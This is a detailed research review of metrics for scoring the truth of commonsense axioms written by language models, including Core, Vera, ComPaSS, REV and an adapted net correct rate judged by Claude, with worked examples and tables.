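Biographies by GPT-2, a small and much older model, scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies just because they were uninformative. Repetition didn't raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model has to generate at least one true fact about a person before repeating it can help.

Core filters the claims after the splitting step and before the checking step. It gives each claim a weight and keeps the set with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No claim in the set may entail another, which removes repetition, and nearly all the claims must follow from the text they came from. The weight measures how informative a claim *c* is:

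weight(*c*) = the smallest value of −log P(*c* | *h*), over all *h* in a list of "bleached" claims

Bleached claims, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes", are true of almost anything in the domain. If one of them makes *c* certain, the probability is 1 and the weight is 0. If *c* has only a 1% chance of being true given the bleached claim that makes it most likely, its weight is about 4.6. Models trained on natural language inference estimate these probabilities and predict which claims entail each other, so their errors affect the score.

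Removing duplicate axioms would be useful, because a model that writes "a person cannot be in two places at once" for 300 different problems shows less knowledge than one that writes 300 different truths. But filtering out obvious axioms would defeat the purpose, since Jayaweera and colleagues want their axioms to be self-evident. The building axiom follows from the meaning of "outside", so a good inference model should give it a probability close to 1 whatever the bleached claims are. Core would then discard it as uninformative, which makes sense for padding in a biography but not for an axiom that may supply a missing step in an inference problem.

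The weakness that Core addresses still matters for axioms, because a metric that measures only truth would give full marks to "A building is a building." Models also add irrelevant truths when no one is trying to game a metric. Amatya and colleagues found them in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each system that answered at length. A truth score for axioms therefore needs a second measure of whether each axiom helps with its problem.

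### Vera, a model trained on labeled statements

Liu and colleagues designed Vera in 2023 for statements that no document settles. It relies entirely on its training, with no search step. They started with the part of Google's T5 language model that reads text, about 5 billion parameters in size, and trained it on about 7 million statements. Most came from two commonsense knowledge bases, Atomic2020 and GenericsKB. About 400,000 came from 19 sets of commonsense questions, which the team automatically converted into statements.

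True statements were easy to collect this way, but the team also needed false ones. They got most of them from three sources:

- **Wrong answers.** Each wrong option in a multiple-choice question became a false statement.
- **Unlikely answers from a model.** A small language model produced 50 answers to a question, and the team used the three it considered least likely, provided each had a probability below 0.15.
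- **Swapped subjects.** For each statement from a knowledge base, the team replaced the subject with three others chosen at random.

The last method can label true statements "incorrect". For example, if it replaces "birds" with "bats" in "birds have wings", Vera is trained to classify "bats have wings" as incorrect. Liu and colleagues knew this data was noisy, so they trained Vera on the knowledge bases first and the questions second, which worked better than mixing them.

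During training, Vera gives each statement a raw score *z*, which can be any number, and converts it to a plausibility score *s* between 0 and 1. The training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, or penalties for mistakes:

- The **binary loss** treats each statement separately. It is −log *s* for a correct statement and −log(1 − *s*) for an incorrect one, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.
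- The **multi-class loss** compares statements made from the same question or knowledge base entry. It is −log(e^*z*₊ / Σ e^*z*), where *z*₊ is the raw score of the correct statement and the sum covers the whole group. It is small when the correct statement clearly outscores its rivals.
- The **contrastive loss** applies to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent statements inside the model. It is small when statements with the same label have similar vectors and statements with different labels do not.

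The multi-class loss trains Vera to separate sentences that differ by only a word or two. It can also magnify the effect of a bad label. If two answers to a question are almost equally good, the loss still favors pushing their scores apart.

The trained model was overconfident, so Liu and colleagues added a correction called temperature scaling. They divided each raw score by a constant *T* before converting it:

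*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

With *T* = 2, for example, a raw score of 2 gives a plausibility of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The team chose the *T* that made the scores best match the share of correct statements in a validation set. Dividing by a positive constant never changes the order of two statements or moves a plausibility across 0.5, so *T* affects Vera's confidence but not its accuracy.

### How well Vera worked

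Vera chose the right answer 81.7% and 83.4% of the time on two groups of benchmarks it had not been trained on. Flan-T5, a model about twice its size, scored 77.6% and 78.9%. Vera also beat the early 2023 version of GPT-4, although Liu and colleagues warned that they may have underestimated GPT-4 because they couldn't see its raw probabilities.

The filtering experiment is the most relevant to axioms. One model wrote background knowledge for commonsense questions, Vera filtered out every statement that it scored at 0.5 or less, and a second model answered the questions using the rest. The second model got 60.5% right without added knowledge, 67.4% with unfiltered knowledge from GPT-3, and 70.7% with filtered knowledge from GPT-3. With knowledge from Rainier, a smaller model trained to write such knowledge, accuracy was 61.8% before filtering and 64.9% after.

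Liu and colleagues report these results as increases of 46% and 233% in the usefulness of the knowledge. Filtering added about three percentage points of accuracy in both cases, but the second percentage is much larger because Rainier's unfiltered knowledge had barely helped.

The team also collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online, and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera identified the errors among these 54 statements with 91% precision and 74% recall, which means it caught 20 of the 27 errors and wrongly flagged two of the corrected statements. For example, ChatGPT claimed that a marble would sink in mercury because it is much less dense. Vera scored this at 0.04 and the corrected version at 0.96.

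Both false alarms were true statements containing the word "impossible". One of them, that it is impossible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle, scored 0.28, while the false version with "possible" scored 0.80. Two cases prove little, but Liu and colleagues also warn that Vera is not very reliable with negations and paraphrases. This is a serious weakness for scoring axioms, because an axiom that supports a contradiction is usually a statement that something does *not* happen, such as "a person who has just been shot does not grin broadly".

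Vera is now mostly of historical interest. It outperformed chatbots that are now long out of date, so that result doesn't show how it compares with current models. Researchers can also get a rating by prompting a general-purpose model, as Jayaweera and colleagues did, without collecting millions of labels. A 2025 method ranks alternatives about as well as Vera without using any commonsense labels.

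### Scores that need no labels

The simplest score of this kind is sentence likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and a common way to score a sentence of *n* words is to average the logarithms:

likelihood score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(word *i* | earlier words)

The average keeps long sentences from scoring badly just because they are long. A model trained on a great deal of text is expected to assign higher probability to sensible sentences than to absurd ones, but reporting bias distorts the score. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "black sheep", an idiom so common that a model can overrate black as a color for sheep.

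Cui and colleagues propose a different score, called ComPaSS, that measures how much a sentence's meaning changes when someone adds a detail. To find out whether penguins are more plausibly black or green, it takes these steps:

1. Write a sentence without the detail: "There is a penguin."
2. Write a version for each candidate: "There is a black penguin" and "There is a green penguin."
3. Have a model convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning.
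4. Rank the candidates by how similar their vectors are to that of the original sentence.

Adding "black" to "penguin" should change the meaning less than adding "green", because readers already picture a penguin as partly black. The method uses the habit of leaving out the obvious as evidence.

The team compared the rankings with human data on the colors of 521 objects, with the shapes of 706 objects in a database of annotated images, and with people's preferred answers to 55 everyday questions. The table shows the rank correlations.

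| Method | Colors | Shapes | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, with a version of Qwen2 | .50 | .33 | .43 |
| ComPaSS, with the same model | .59 | .48 | .46 |
| ComPaSS, with EVA-CLIP | .63 | .48 | .41 |
| Vera | .59 | .30 | .46 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model, and ComPaSS does better on all three tests. EVA-CLIP was trained on pictures as well as text, which helped with colors but not with everyday questions. With an ordinary RoBERTa model, ComPaSS was no better than likelihood on one set of colors and clearly worse on shapes. ComPaSS needs a model that gives clearly different vectors to sentences with different meanings.

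The correlations are modest, but choosing between two options is much easier than ranking a dozen. ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP correctly picked the more plausible of two colors for an object 95.4% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 94.6% of the time.

The main limitation of ComPaSS for checking axioms is that it only ranks alternatives. Cui and colleagues found no natural cutoff at which a change in meaning becomes implausible, so the method can rank "black" above "green" without showing that either is acceptable. An axiom usually comes without alternatives, so someone would have to choose a detail to remove and invent replacements for it, such as "cries" or "sleeps" in place of "does not grin". The result would depend on those choices, and a false axiom could still rank first if all the replacements were absurd.

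### Calibrated scores and borrowed labels

If Vera's scores are well calibrated, about 80% of statements that score 0.8 are correct, so the average score for a set of axioms estimates the fraction that are true. Neither ComPaSS nor a document check offers this advantage. A researcher can also choose the threshold to suit the task. Someone feeding axioms into a logic solver might keep only those above 0.9, because one false rule can invalidate a proof. Someone collecting candidates for people to review might accept anything above 0.3.

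But calibration is always relative to a set of labels. A score of 0.8 means about 80% of similar statements in the validation data had the label "correct". On the benchmarks, Vera's scores differed from the actual share of correct statements by at most 3 percentage points on average. On knowledge written by language models, the gap reached 8 points. Axioms are also written by language models, so the 8-point gap is the better guide to how far off Vera's scores could be for them.

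Vera's training labels are a deeper problem. Some come from questions with a single official answer, and others come from GenericsKB, a collection of generics, which are generalizations like "birds fly" that count as correct despite the exceptions. Counting them as correct is reasonable, but it means that a high score for a generic partly reflects a decision by the people who built the training data.

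Vera also scores any text, including text it was not designed to evaluate. For example, it would return a number for an explanation that only restates the premise, even though such an explanation has no commonsense plausibility to measure.

Someone using a scorer like Vera for axioms could label a sample by hand and choose a new *T*. Since *T* is a single number, a few hundred labels might be enough. The new *T* could make the average score trustworthy again, but it would not change the order of the statements, so a false axiom that scored above a true one would still do so. Fixing that would require retraining the scorer on better labels.

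## The net correct rate and how it was adapted to axioms

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, designed the net correct rate (NCR) for factual questions with known answers. It works well for those questions because a model can decline to answer. Jayaweera and colleagues' version for axioms lacks that option, and its scores depend heavily on which ratings the researchers count as correct.

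### Right answers minus wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, which is a database of facts that people query. A database that lacks a fact returns nothing, but a model often makes up a plausible answer. The team therefore sorted answers into three groups:

- **Correct:** the answer matches the one recorded in the dataset.
- **Wrong:** the model commits to an answer that doesn't match.
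- **Uninformative:** the model commits to nothing. "I do not know" counts, and so does an empty reply or one word repeated over and over.

The metric uses the shares of correct and wrong answers among all *N* questions:

- correct rate: CR = number correct / *N*
- wrong rate: WR = number wrong / *N*
- net correct rate: NCR = CR − WR

NCR runs from −1, if every answer is wrong, to 1, if every answer is correct. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 30 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it guessed on those 30 and got 10 right, its correct rate would rise to 0.6 but its NCR would fall to 0.2.

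Zheng and colleagues justify the formula with the principle that model A is better than model B if A has a higher correct rate (CR) and a lower wrong rate (WR). They express this as CR(A) − CR(B) > WR(A) − WR(B), which rearranges to NCR(A) > NCR(B). But the inequality also ranks pairs of models that the principle doesn't, such as when A gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Ranking those pairs this way treats one wrong answer as exactly cancelling one right answer.

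That exchange rate is a choice. A wrong answer costs little in a pub quiz and a great deal in a question about drug doses. A more general score would be CR − *k* × WR, where *k* is the cost of a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average by answering only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, as in NCR, guessing pays off above 50% confidence. With *k* = 3, it pays off only above 75%.

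The test used 3,000 questions from three public datasets based on Wikipedia. The datasets' facts date from 2018 or earlier, so every model's training data probably included them. The team used another set of questions for things that no training data could cover, such as the results of future Olympics or the birthdays of invented people, and scored it separately by the share of uninformative answers.

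### When declining beats guessing

The table shows results for six of the 26 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, with four worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Uninformative | NCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.2% | 29.0% | 9.9% | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.6% | 33.7% | 2.7% | 0.299 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 34.1% | 14.6% | 51.3% | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% | 49.3% | 2.5% | −0.010 |
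| Gemma-Instruct 7B | 14.2% | 16.2% | 69.6% | −0.020 |
| Llama 1 13B | 47.4% | 49.7% | 2.9% | −0.022 |

Zheng and colleagues draw attention to the last two rows. Llama 1 13B gave more than three times as many correct answers as Gemma-Instruct 7B, but its NCR was slightly lower because it guessed at nearly everything. The difference amounts to only about eight correct answers in 3,000, so it is fairer to call the two models tied. Without the worked examples, Llama 1 13B was well ahead, with an NCR of 0.068 against −0.181 for Gemma-Instruct 7B.

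Llama 2 Chat 70B is a more convincing case. It gave 14 percentage points fewer correct answers than Llama 3 8B but 35 points fewer wrong ones, and its NCR was about 0.2 higher. It is probably the better model for someone who plans to act on the answers without checking them.

Prompting can make a model more cautious. Replacing two of the four worked examples with questions whose answer was "unsure" lowered Llama 3 70B's correct rate from 63.6% to 53.6%. It lowered the wrong rate more, from 33.7% to 18.9%, so the NCR rose to 0.347.

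The NCR can also reward too much caution. A model that answered "unsure" to every question would score 0, and 17 of the 26 models scored below 0 in the test with four worked examples. Most people would still find Llama 1 13B more useful than a model that never answers. This is a good reason to report the correct and wrong rates alongside the NCR.

### From questions to axioms

Jayaweera and colleagues applied the metric to axioms in four steps:

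1. Have a model write an axiom for each of the 2,000 SNLI pairs and 2,000 ANLI pairs.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, rate each axiom from 1 to 10.
3. Label an axiom correct if its rating is at or above a threshold, and wrong otherwise.
4. Subtract the share labeled wrong from the share labeled correct.

Judging is much harder here than in the original study. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to label answers that were not an exact match, but it only had to compare each answer with a recorded one, such as "W Shakespeare" with "William Shakespeare". An axiom has no recorded answer, so Claude has to rely on its own knowledge and judgment of what deserves a 7 or a 9.

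The adaptation also drops the uninformative class. Every axiom is either correct or wrong, so the two rates add up to 1, and the wrong rate is 1 − CR. Substituting this into the formula gives:

NCR = CR − (1 − CR) = 2CR − 1

For axioms, NCR adds no information to the correct rate. Both metrics rank models and datasets in the same order, and NCR no longer rewards a model for abstaining, because a model cannot abstain.

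The formula changes how the results look by doubling every difference, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the correct rate becomes a gap of 0.4 in NCR. It also gives a negative score to any model with fewer than half its axioms labeled correct. For example, an NCR of −0.12 means that 44% of the axioms were correct.

The sign of the NCR is even less informative when comparing the two studies. On factual questions, Llama 1 13B and Gemma-Instruct 7B both had an NCR of about −0.02, but their correct rates were 47% and 14%. On axioms, an NCR of −0.02 always means a correct rate of 49%.

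Some axioms would fit the missing class well. For an ANLI problem about who can request a birth certificate, a model wrote that siblings typically count as immediate family, "which may or may not be included in specific definitions or policies". The second half weakens the claim so much that the sentence is hard to call false, but it also doesn't help resolve the problem. A person sorting axioms by hand might call it uninformative, but the adapted metric counts it as either a success or a failure.

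### The scores in two versions of the study

Jayaweera and colleagues first published their study in July 2025 and have revised it several times. The first version used a threshold of 6, and the version current in December 2026 uses 9. The current version also adds gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and gives NCR as a percentage. The table puts all scores on the scale from −1 to 1, and its last column shows the correct rate (CR), calculated from NCR = 2CR − 1.

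| Version | Threshold | Model | Dataset | NCR | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6 | Llama-3.1-70B | SNLI | 0.399 | 70.0% |
| July 2025 | 6 | Llama-3.1-70B | ANLI | 0.574 | 78.7% |
| Current | 9 | Llama-3.1-70B | SNLI | −0.121 | 44.0% |
| Current | 9 | Llama-3.1-70B | ANLI | −0.250 | 37.5% |
| Current | 9 | gpt-oss-120b | SNLI | 0.279 | 64.0% |
| Current | 9 | gpt-oss-120b | ANLI | 0.143 | 57.2% |

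In July 2025, Llama-3.1-70B had positive scores, which suggested that it wrote mostly true axioms, and it appeared to do better on ANLI, the harder dataset. In the current version, its scores are negative, which suggests that it writes mostly false axioms, and it does worse on ANLI.

The two datasets' NCRs differ by 0.175 in the first version and by 0.129 in the current one. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. With 2,000 axioms per dataset, random variation in which pairs the team picked would usually move an NCR by no more than about 0.04 in either direction.

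The stricter threshold could explain both changes, since raising a threshold can only move axioms from correct to wrong, which would lower both scores. If the axioms and ratings had stayed the same, the drop in the correct rate would equal the share of axioms rated 6, 7 or 8, which would be 26% on SNLI and 41% on ANLI. ANLI would then have fewer poor axioms than SNLI, but also fewer excellent ones. This is plausible, because ANLI's long passages might lead a model to write cautious, complicated statements that a judge finds acceptable but not self-evident.

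Other things changed besides the threshold. The current scores are averages over five runs, and the team may have generated new axioms for them. Averaging makes a score steadier but shouldn't lower it by half a point or more. New axioms could have a much larger effect, especially if the prompt or the model's settings also changed. One revision also describes the ratings as a measure of helpfulness, while the current one describes them as a measure of factuality. If the judge's instructions changed too, a 7 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

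Anyone with the July 2025 ratings could find how much of the drop comes from the threshold by counting how many ratings are 9 or above. If about 44% of the SNLI ratings and 37% of the ANLI ratings were that high, the threshold would account for the whole change. If the shares were closer to 60%, something else must have lowered the scores.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both scores come from the same version and use the same threshold. On both datasets, gpt-oss-120b's correct rate is about 20 percentage points higher than Llama's. In their summary of the current version, Jayaweera and colleagues say that Llama's axioms are more often incorrect than correct, but that is true only if an axiom rated 8 out of 10 counts as incorrect. The scores show only that Claude gave a 9 or 10 to more of gpt-oss-120b's axioms than to Llama's. If many of Llama's axioms got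 a 7 or 8, the gap might be much smaller at a threshold of 6.

### How the threshold changes a score

Suppose a judge gives ten axioms the ratings 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2. The average is 7. The table shows the NCR for each threshold from 6 to 10.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | NCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | −0.8 |

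The same axioms and ratings can produce a good score, a bad score or a score of zero, depending on the threshold. Each axiom that drops below the threshold moves from the correct group to the wrong one, which lowers the NCR by 2/*n* in a set of *n* axioms, or by 0.2 in a set of ten.

Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model's axioms get the ratings 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. At any threshold from 6 to 9, five of them are correct, so the model's NCR is 0. The first model is ahead by 0.6 at a threshold of 6 but behind by 0.4 at 9. The first model usually writes decent axioms, while the second writes either excellent ones or bad ones, and a single score can't show this difference.

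Both thresholds that Jayaweera and colleagues used are defensible. A threshold of 9 fits their definition of an axiom as a self-evident principle, because a judge who gives a self-evident statement only an 8 must have found something wrong with it. A strict threshold also suits one of their uses for the ratings, which is choosing axioms to pass to another model.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a judge might rate "birds fly" 8 out of 10 because of its exceptions, and a threshold of 9 would then class it with "birds have gills". A rating of 8 could mean "true, with exceptions" or "not quite true", depending on how the judge uses the scale. Researchers can find out which only by comparing the judge's ratings with people's judgments.

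### Better ways to report the ratings

The simplest remedy is to publish how many axioms received each rating. These ten counts per model and dataset would let readers calculate the NCR at any threshold, without new axioms or ratings. Even starting again would be cheap, since Jayaweera and colleagues put the cost of all the model calls in one version of their study at under $150.

The average rating would also avoid a threshold, but it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9 and hides the difference between the two imaginary models above, which average 7 and 6.5.

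Researchers who want a single threshold could choose the one that best reproduces a few hundred human labels, much as they could refit Vera's *T*. The correct rate would then estimate the share of axioms that people consider true. Jayaweera and colleagues checked too few ratings by hand to choose between thresholds of 6 and 9.

Another remedy is to let the judge label an axiom uncertain, which restores the third class. If a rating of 8 or more means correct, 4 or less means wrong, and anything between means uncertain, the first ten ratings give five correct axioms and two wrong ones, so the NCR is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Raising the upper cutoff from 6 to 9, with the lower one fixed at 4, reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.1, whereas with two classes it fell to −0.4. The score still depends on the cutoffs, but only half as much, because an axiom that loses its "correct" label becomes uncertain instead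 of wrong.

The judge could also report its uncertainty directly. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) proposes using a language model as a judge within a kind of logic that tolerates missing and conflicting information. In such a scheme, the judge reports separately whether it could verify a statement and whether it could refute it. This leads to four possible outcomes:

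| | Refuted | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | Conflicting | Correct |
| **Not verified** | Wrong | Unknown |

The proposal would suit axioms, though it was not designed for scoring them. CR and WR would come from the "correct" and "wrong" cells, and the other two cells would count as zero. If a judge kept giving low ratings because it was unsure, those axioms would go in the "unknown" cell instead of pushing the NCR below zero. The researcher would need to report the size of that cell, since a score near zero could mean either that true and false axioms balance out or that the judge classed almost no axioms as correct or wrong.

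In the original metric, however, uninformative answers come from the model being tested and are a sign that it can decline questions beyond its knowledge. An "unknown" from a judge shows only that the judge could not decide. To restore the original purpose of NCR, researchers would have to let the model that writes the axioms reply that no general knowledge settles the question. That would be the right reply for the woman in the green headscarf, whose age nobody can infer from the caption.

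Suppose a model writes 100 axioms, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. Its NCR is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Given the option to decline, it might drop 30 of the false axioms and, by mistake, 10 of the true ones. The correct rate, still out of 100, would fall from 60% to 50%, but the NCR would rise to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With the option to decline, NCR would therefore again add information to the correct rate.

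### Scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published net correct rates for axioms written by models released in 2026. The closest equivalent is a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, many evaluations encourage models to guess because a wrong answer costs no more than declining. Its main score is NCR multiplied by 100:

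index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. This is weak evidence of how models would do on axioms, because the test's questions were deliberately chosen to be hard even for the best models, while an axiom should be obvious to almost anyone. A model could easily get obscure facts wrong and still correctly state that people outside a building are not inside it.

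The results show that knowing more and guessing less are still separate abilities. In rankings from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers correct. But Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, meaning it was the least likely to give a wrong answer when it could have declined. No comparable figures exist for axioms, because the adapted metric gives models no credit for declining.

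In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. It published the old and new scores together and explained that only the questions had changed. A similar comparison for the axiom study would apply both thresholds, 6 and 9, to the same set of ratings.

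## Why a helpful axiom is not the same as a true one

Jayaweera and colleagues present the net correct rate as a measure of factuality, but it is based on ratings of helpfulness. They told Claude the right answer and asked how helpful each axiom was for reaching it. True axioms are often helpful, but when an axiom is only one of the two, the score reflects its helpfulness rather than its truth.

### What the judge had to rate

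*Commonsense on Demand*, a revised version of the study by Jayaweera and colleagues, includes the prompt for the judge, Claude. The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis, the axiom and the gold label. Claude had to rate the axiom from 1 ("not helpful at all") to 10 ("very helpful") with the gold label in mind and add a very short explanation, but nothing in the prompt refers to truth.

The team writes that the judge, Claude, evaluates factual plausibility independently of the model's later predictions. This is accurate in that Claude's input did not include the label the model later chose, but it did include the correct label.

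An axiom can be true or false, and either kind can be helpful or unhelpful. Each cell of the table covers one of these four combinations and gives an axiom, the problem it belongs to and the right answer.

| | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "A person standing outside a building is not inside it." People stand talking in front of a building; they aren't inside it (entailment). | "A mother is typically a woman who helps her child." A woman helps a girl with an experiment; she is the girl's mother (neutral). |
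| **False** | "A person who has been shot never grins again." A woman has a very big grin; she has been shot (contradiction). | "Women in green headscarves are young." A woman wears a green headscarf; she is young (neutral). |

A judge of truth should accept the statements in the top row, and a judge of helpfulness should accept those in the left column. They disagree about the mother and about the person who never grins again. Whether a helpfulness rating is a decent substitute for a truth rating depends on how rare such cases are.

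### True axioms that mislead

The axiom about mothers comes from the team's own examples. Without it, the model correctly answered neutral and explained that the caption didn't confirm the relationship, but it switched to entailment when given the axiom. The axiom describes what mothers do, but the inference needs a claim about who helps girls with experiments, and that might also be a teacher.

In a similar case from the July 2025 version, the hypothesis is that a guitarist is playing for cash. Musicians often play for money, but that doesn't establish whether this one is.

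Jayaweera and colleagues call such axioms overly generalized, but a narrower axiom wouldn't necessarily be better. For example, "Mothers of schoolgirls typically help them with experiments" is less general and misleads in the same way.

The harm appears in the results for neutral pairs. The table shows each model's accuracy without axioms and then with them.

| Model and dataset | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
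|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 96.0% → 98.3% | 53.4% → 65.6% | 57.1% → 31.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 86.3% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 69.0% | 95.8% → 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 73.3% → 85.4% | 63.3% → 65.8% | 51.4% → 36.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 65.8% → 80.2% | 63.9% → 76.0% | 76.1% → 43.0% |

The team's explanation is that models default to "neutral" when they lack background knowledge, and that axioms supply it. But the same pattern would appear if axioms only made the models less likely to answer "neutral", whether or not that answer was right. The prompt for writing axioms may encourage this, because it calls for knowledge that connects the two texts, and there may be no connection in a neutral pair.

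*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often true statements mislead models in this way, using 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with a true statement that doesn't apply to it and a false statement that seems to apply. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, the true statement might give the figure for 2016, and the false one would give that same figure for 2015, so both lead to the same wrong answer.

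The team tested six open-weight models on questions the models could answer correctly unaided. The true statement led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false one 75.4% of the time. On a subset of 200 questions, the models also had to indicate whether the true statement applied. When they correctly indicated that it didn't, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

False statements were much more harmful than true but inapplicable ones, but the true ones still caused errors. When Wang and colleagues added a statement of the correct fact, the errors caused by the inapplicable statement fell to 0.9%. Neutral pairs don't have this protection, because their premises don't settle the matter. Wang and colleagues tested fairly small models on questions about specific facts, so the percentages may not carry over to axioms.

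### Scores by label

The July 2025 SNLI scores look much more like a measure of helpfulness than of truth once the gold labels are separated. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Gold label | Pairs | Correct rate | Axioms counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 689 | 0.9404 | 41 |
| Contradiction | 651 | 0.8986 | 66 |
| Neutral | 660 | 0.2515 | 494 |

Neutral pairs make up a third of the sample but account for 82% of the axioms counted as wrong. Without them, the scores would be:

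- CR = (689 × 0.9404 + 651 × 0.8986) / 1,340 ≈ 0.92
- NCR = 2 × 0.92 − 1 ≈ 0.84

The mix of labels in a dataset can change the NCR a great deal. The NCR for all 2,000 pairs was 0.399, but it would have been about 0.17 if half the pairs had been neutral and the rest split evenly between the other labels, with the same correct rate for each label.

The model wrote its axioms without access to the gold label, and they are unlikely to be so much less accurate for captions that happen to be paired with a neutral hypothesis. The gap is easier to explain if judges were rating helpfulness. A judge who knows that the answer is neutral has good reason to give "musicians often play for money" a low rating, since it pushes the reader toward entailment. That rating fairly reflects the axiom's usefulness, but the metric counts it as a factual error.

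Even so, some of the 494 axioms are probably false, like the sentence about headscarves. To find out how many, a judge would have to read them without seeing the captions or labels.

An axiom can be both true and helpful for a neutral pair. For example, "Girls get help with experiments from teachers as well as from parents" would show why the caption leaves the relationship open. But the model would have to describe what doesn't follow, and asking it for the knowledge that connects two texts doesn't encourage that.

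### Explanations that restate the problem

In July 2025, the team used the same method to score the one-sentence explanations that the model gave with its direct answers. The explanations had NCRs of 0.653 and 0.6 on the two datasets, compared with 0.399 and 0.574 for the axioms. If the metric measured truth, these scores would mean that the model is better at stating commonsense facts when it isn't asked for them.

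A more likely reason is that the explanations tended to restate the problem. For example, "The caption does not confirm that the woman is the girl's mother" fits the gold label, so a judge who has seen that label will probably find it very helpful. Restatement would therefore raise the score most on neutral pairs, where axioms do worst.

A metric that rewards helpfulness can give a high score to an explanation that only restates the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) tested "vacuous" explanations, which merge the problem and its answer into one sentence and add nothing, such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." Two existing metrics that measure how much an explanation helps a model predict the label gave these explanations high scores. *RORA* (2024) describes the same flaw.

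The metric that Chen and colleagues proposed instead, also called REV, uses two trained models. One sees only the vacuous explanation *b*, and the other sees *b* together with the real explanation *r*:

REV = log P(label | *r*, *b*) − log P(label | *b*)

If the real explanation raises the probability of the label from 60% to 90%, its score is about 0.41. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different label scores below 0.

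REV would probably rank a good axiom above a restatement, which is an improvement. But it doesn't measure truth either, and an explanation can get a positive score by adding new support for a wrong label. The false statement "A person who has been shot never grins again" could score very well because it adds new information and leads to the right answer.

### How knowing the answer affects a judge

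A judge who knows the right answer can seem to be checking an argument when it is mostly checking the conclusion. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight models look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems. With the right answer in front of them, the models' balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. (This is the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed.)

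The models got much better at catching solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which they could do by comparing the two answers. The team found no evidence that the models got better at catching the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

The team then took solutions with wrong answers and told the models that those answers were correct. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they were given no answer. Strong models were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the false one.

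Findings from other studies differ on how closely judges follow the answer they are given. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that models grading physics questions followed a deliberately false solution, sometimes giving correct work almost no marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a judge that was too lenient with solutions that looked plausible or correct. In two cases, it identified the student's main error but still gave too high a score. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), however, judges often disregarded a supplied answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

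Claude's ratings of axioms therefore probably reflect both the gold label and its own knowledge, but nobody knows in what proportion. This matters most when the gold label is doubtful, as is the case for many NLI labels.

One of the published successes pairs the correct label with a bad argument. It uses an ANLI passage about Maurice Généreux, a Canadian doctor who prescribed medication for assisted suicide in 1996 and became the first doctor in North America convicted of doing so. Jack Kevorkian was convicted later, in 1999, according to the passage. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux, and the gold label is contradiction.

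The model wrote, correctly, that a person's actions can't influence what someone else has already done. With this axiom it reached the gold label, so Jayaweera and colleagues list the case as one where the axiom helped. But 1999 is when Kevorkian was convicted, and he had been openly assisting suicides since 1990, well before Généreux wrote the prescriptions. Without the axiom, the model answered neutral and pointed out that the passage gives only the order of the convictions, which was better reasoning even though the answer was counted as an error.

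### Using only the best-rated axioms

The team also used Claude's ratings to decide when a model should rely on an axiom. If an axiom's rating reached a threshold, they kept the answer the model had given with the axiom. Otherwise, they kept its answer without one. They chose each threshold using 500 pairs and applied it to the remaining 1,500. The best threshold was 8 for Llama on ANLI and 9 in the other three cases.

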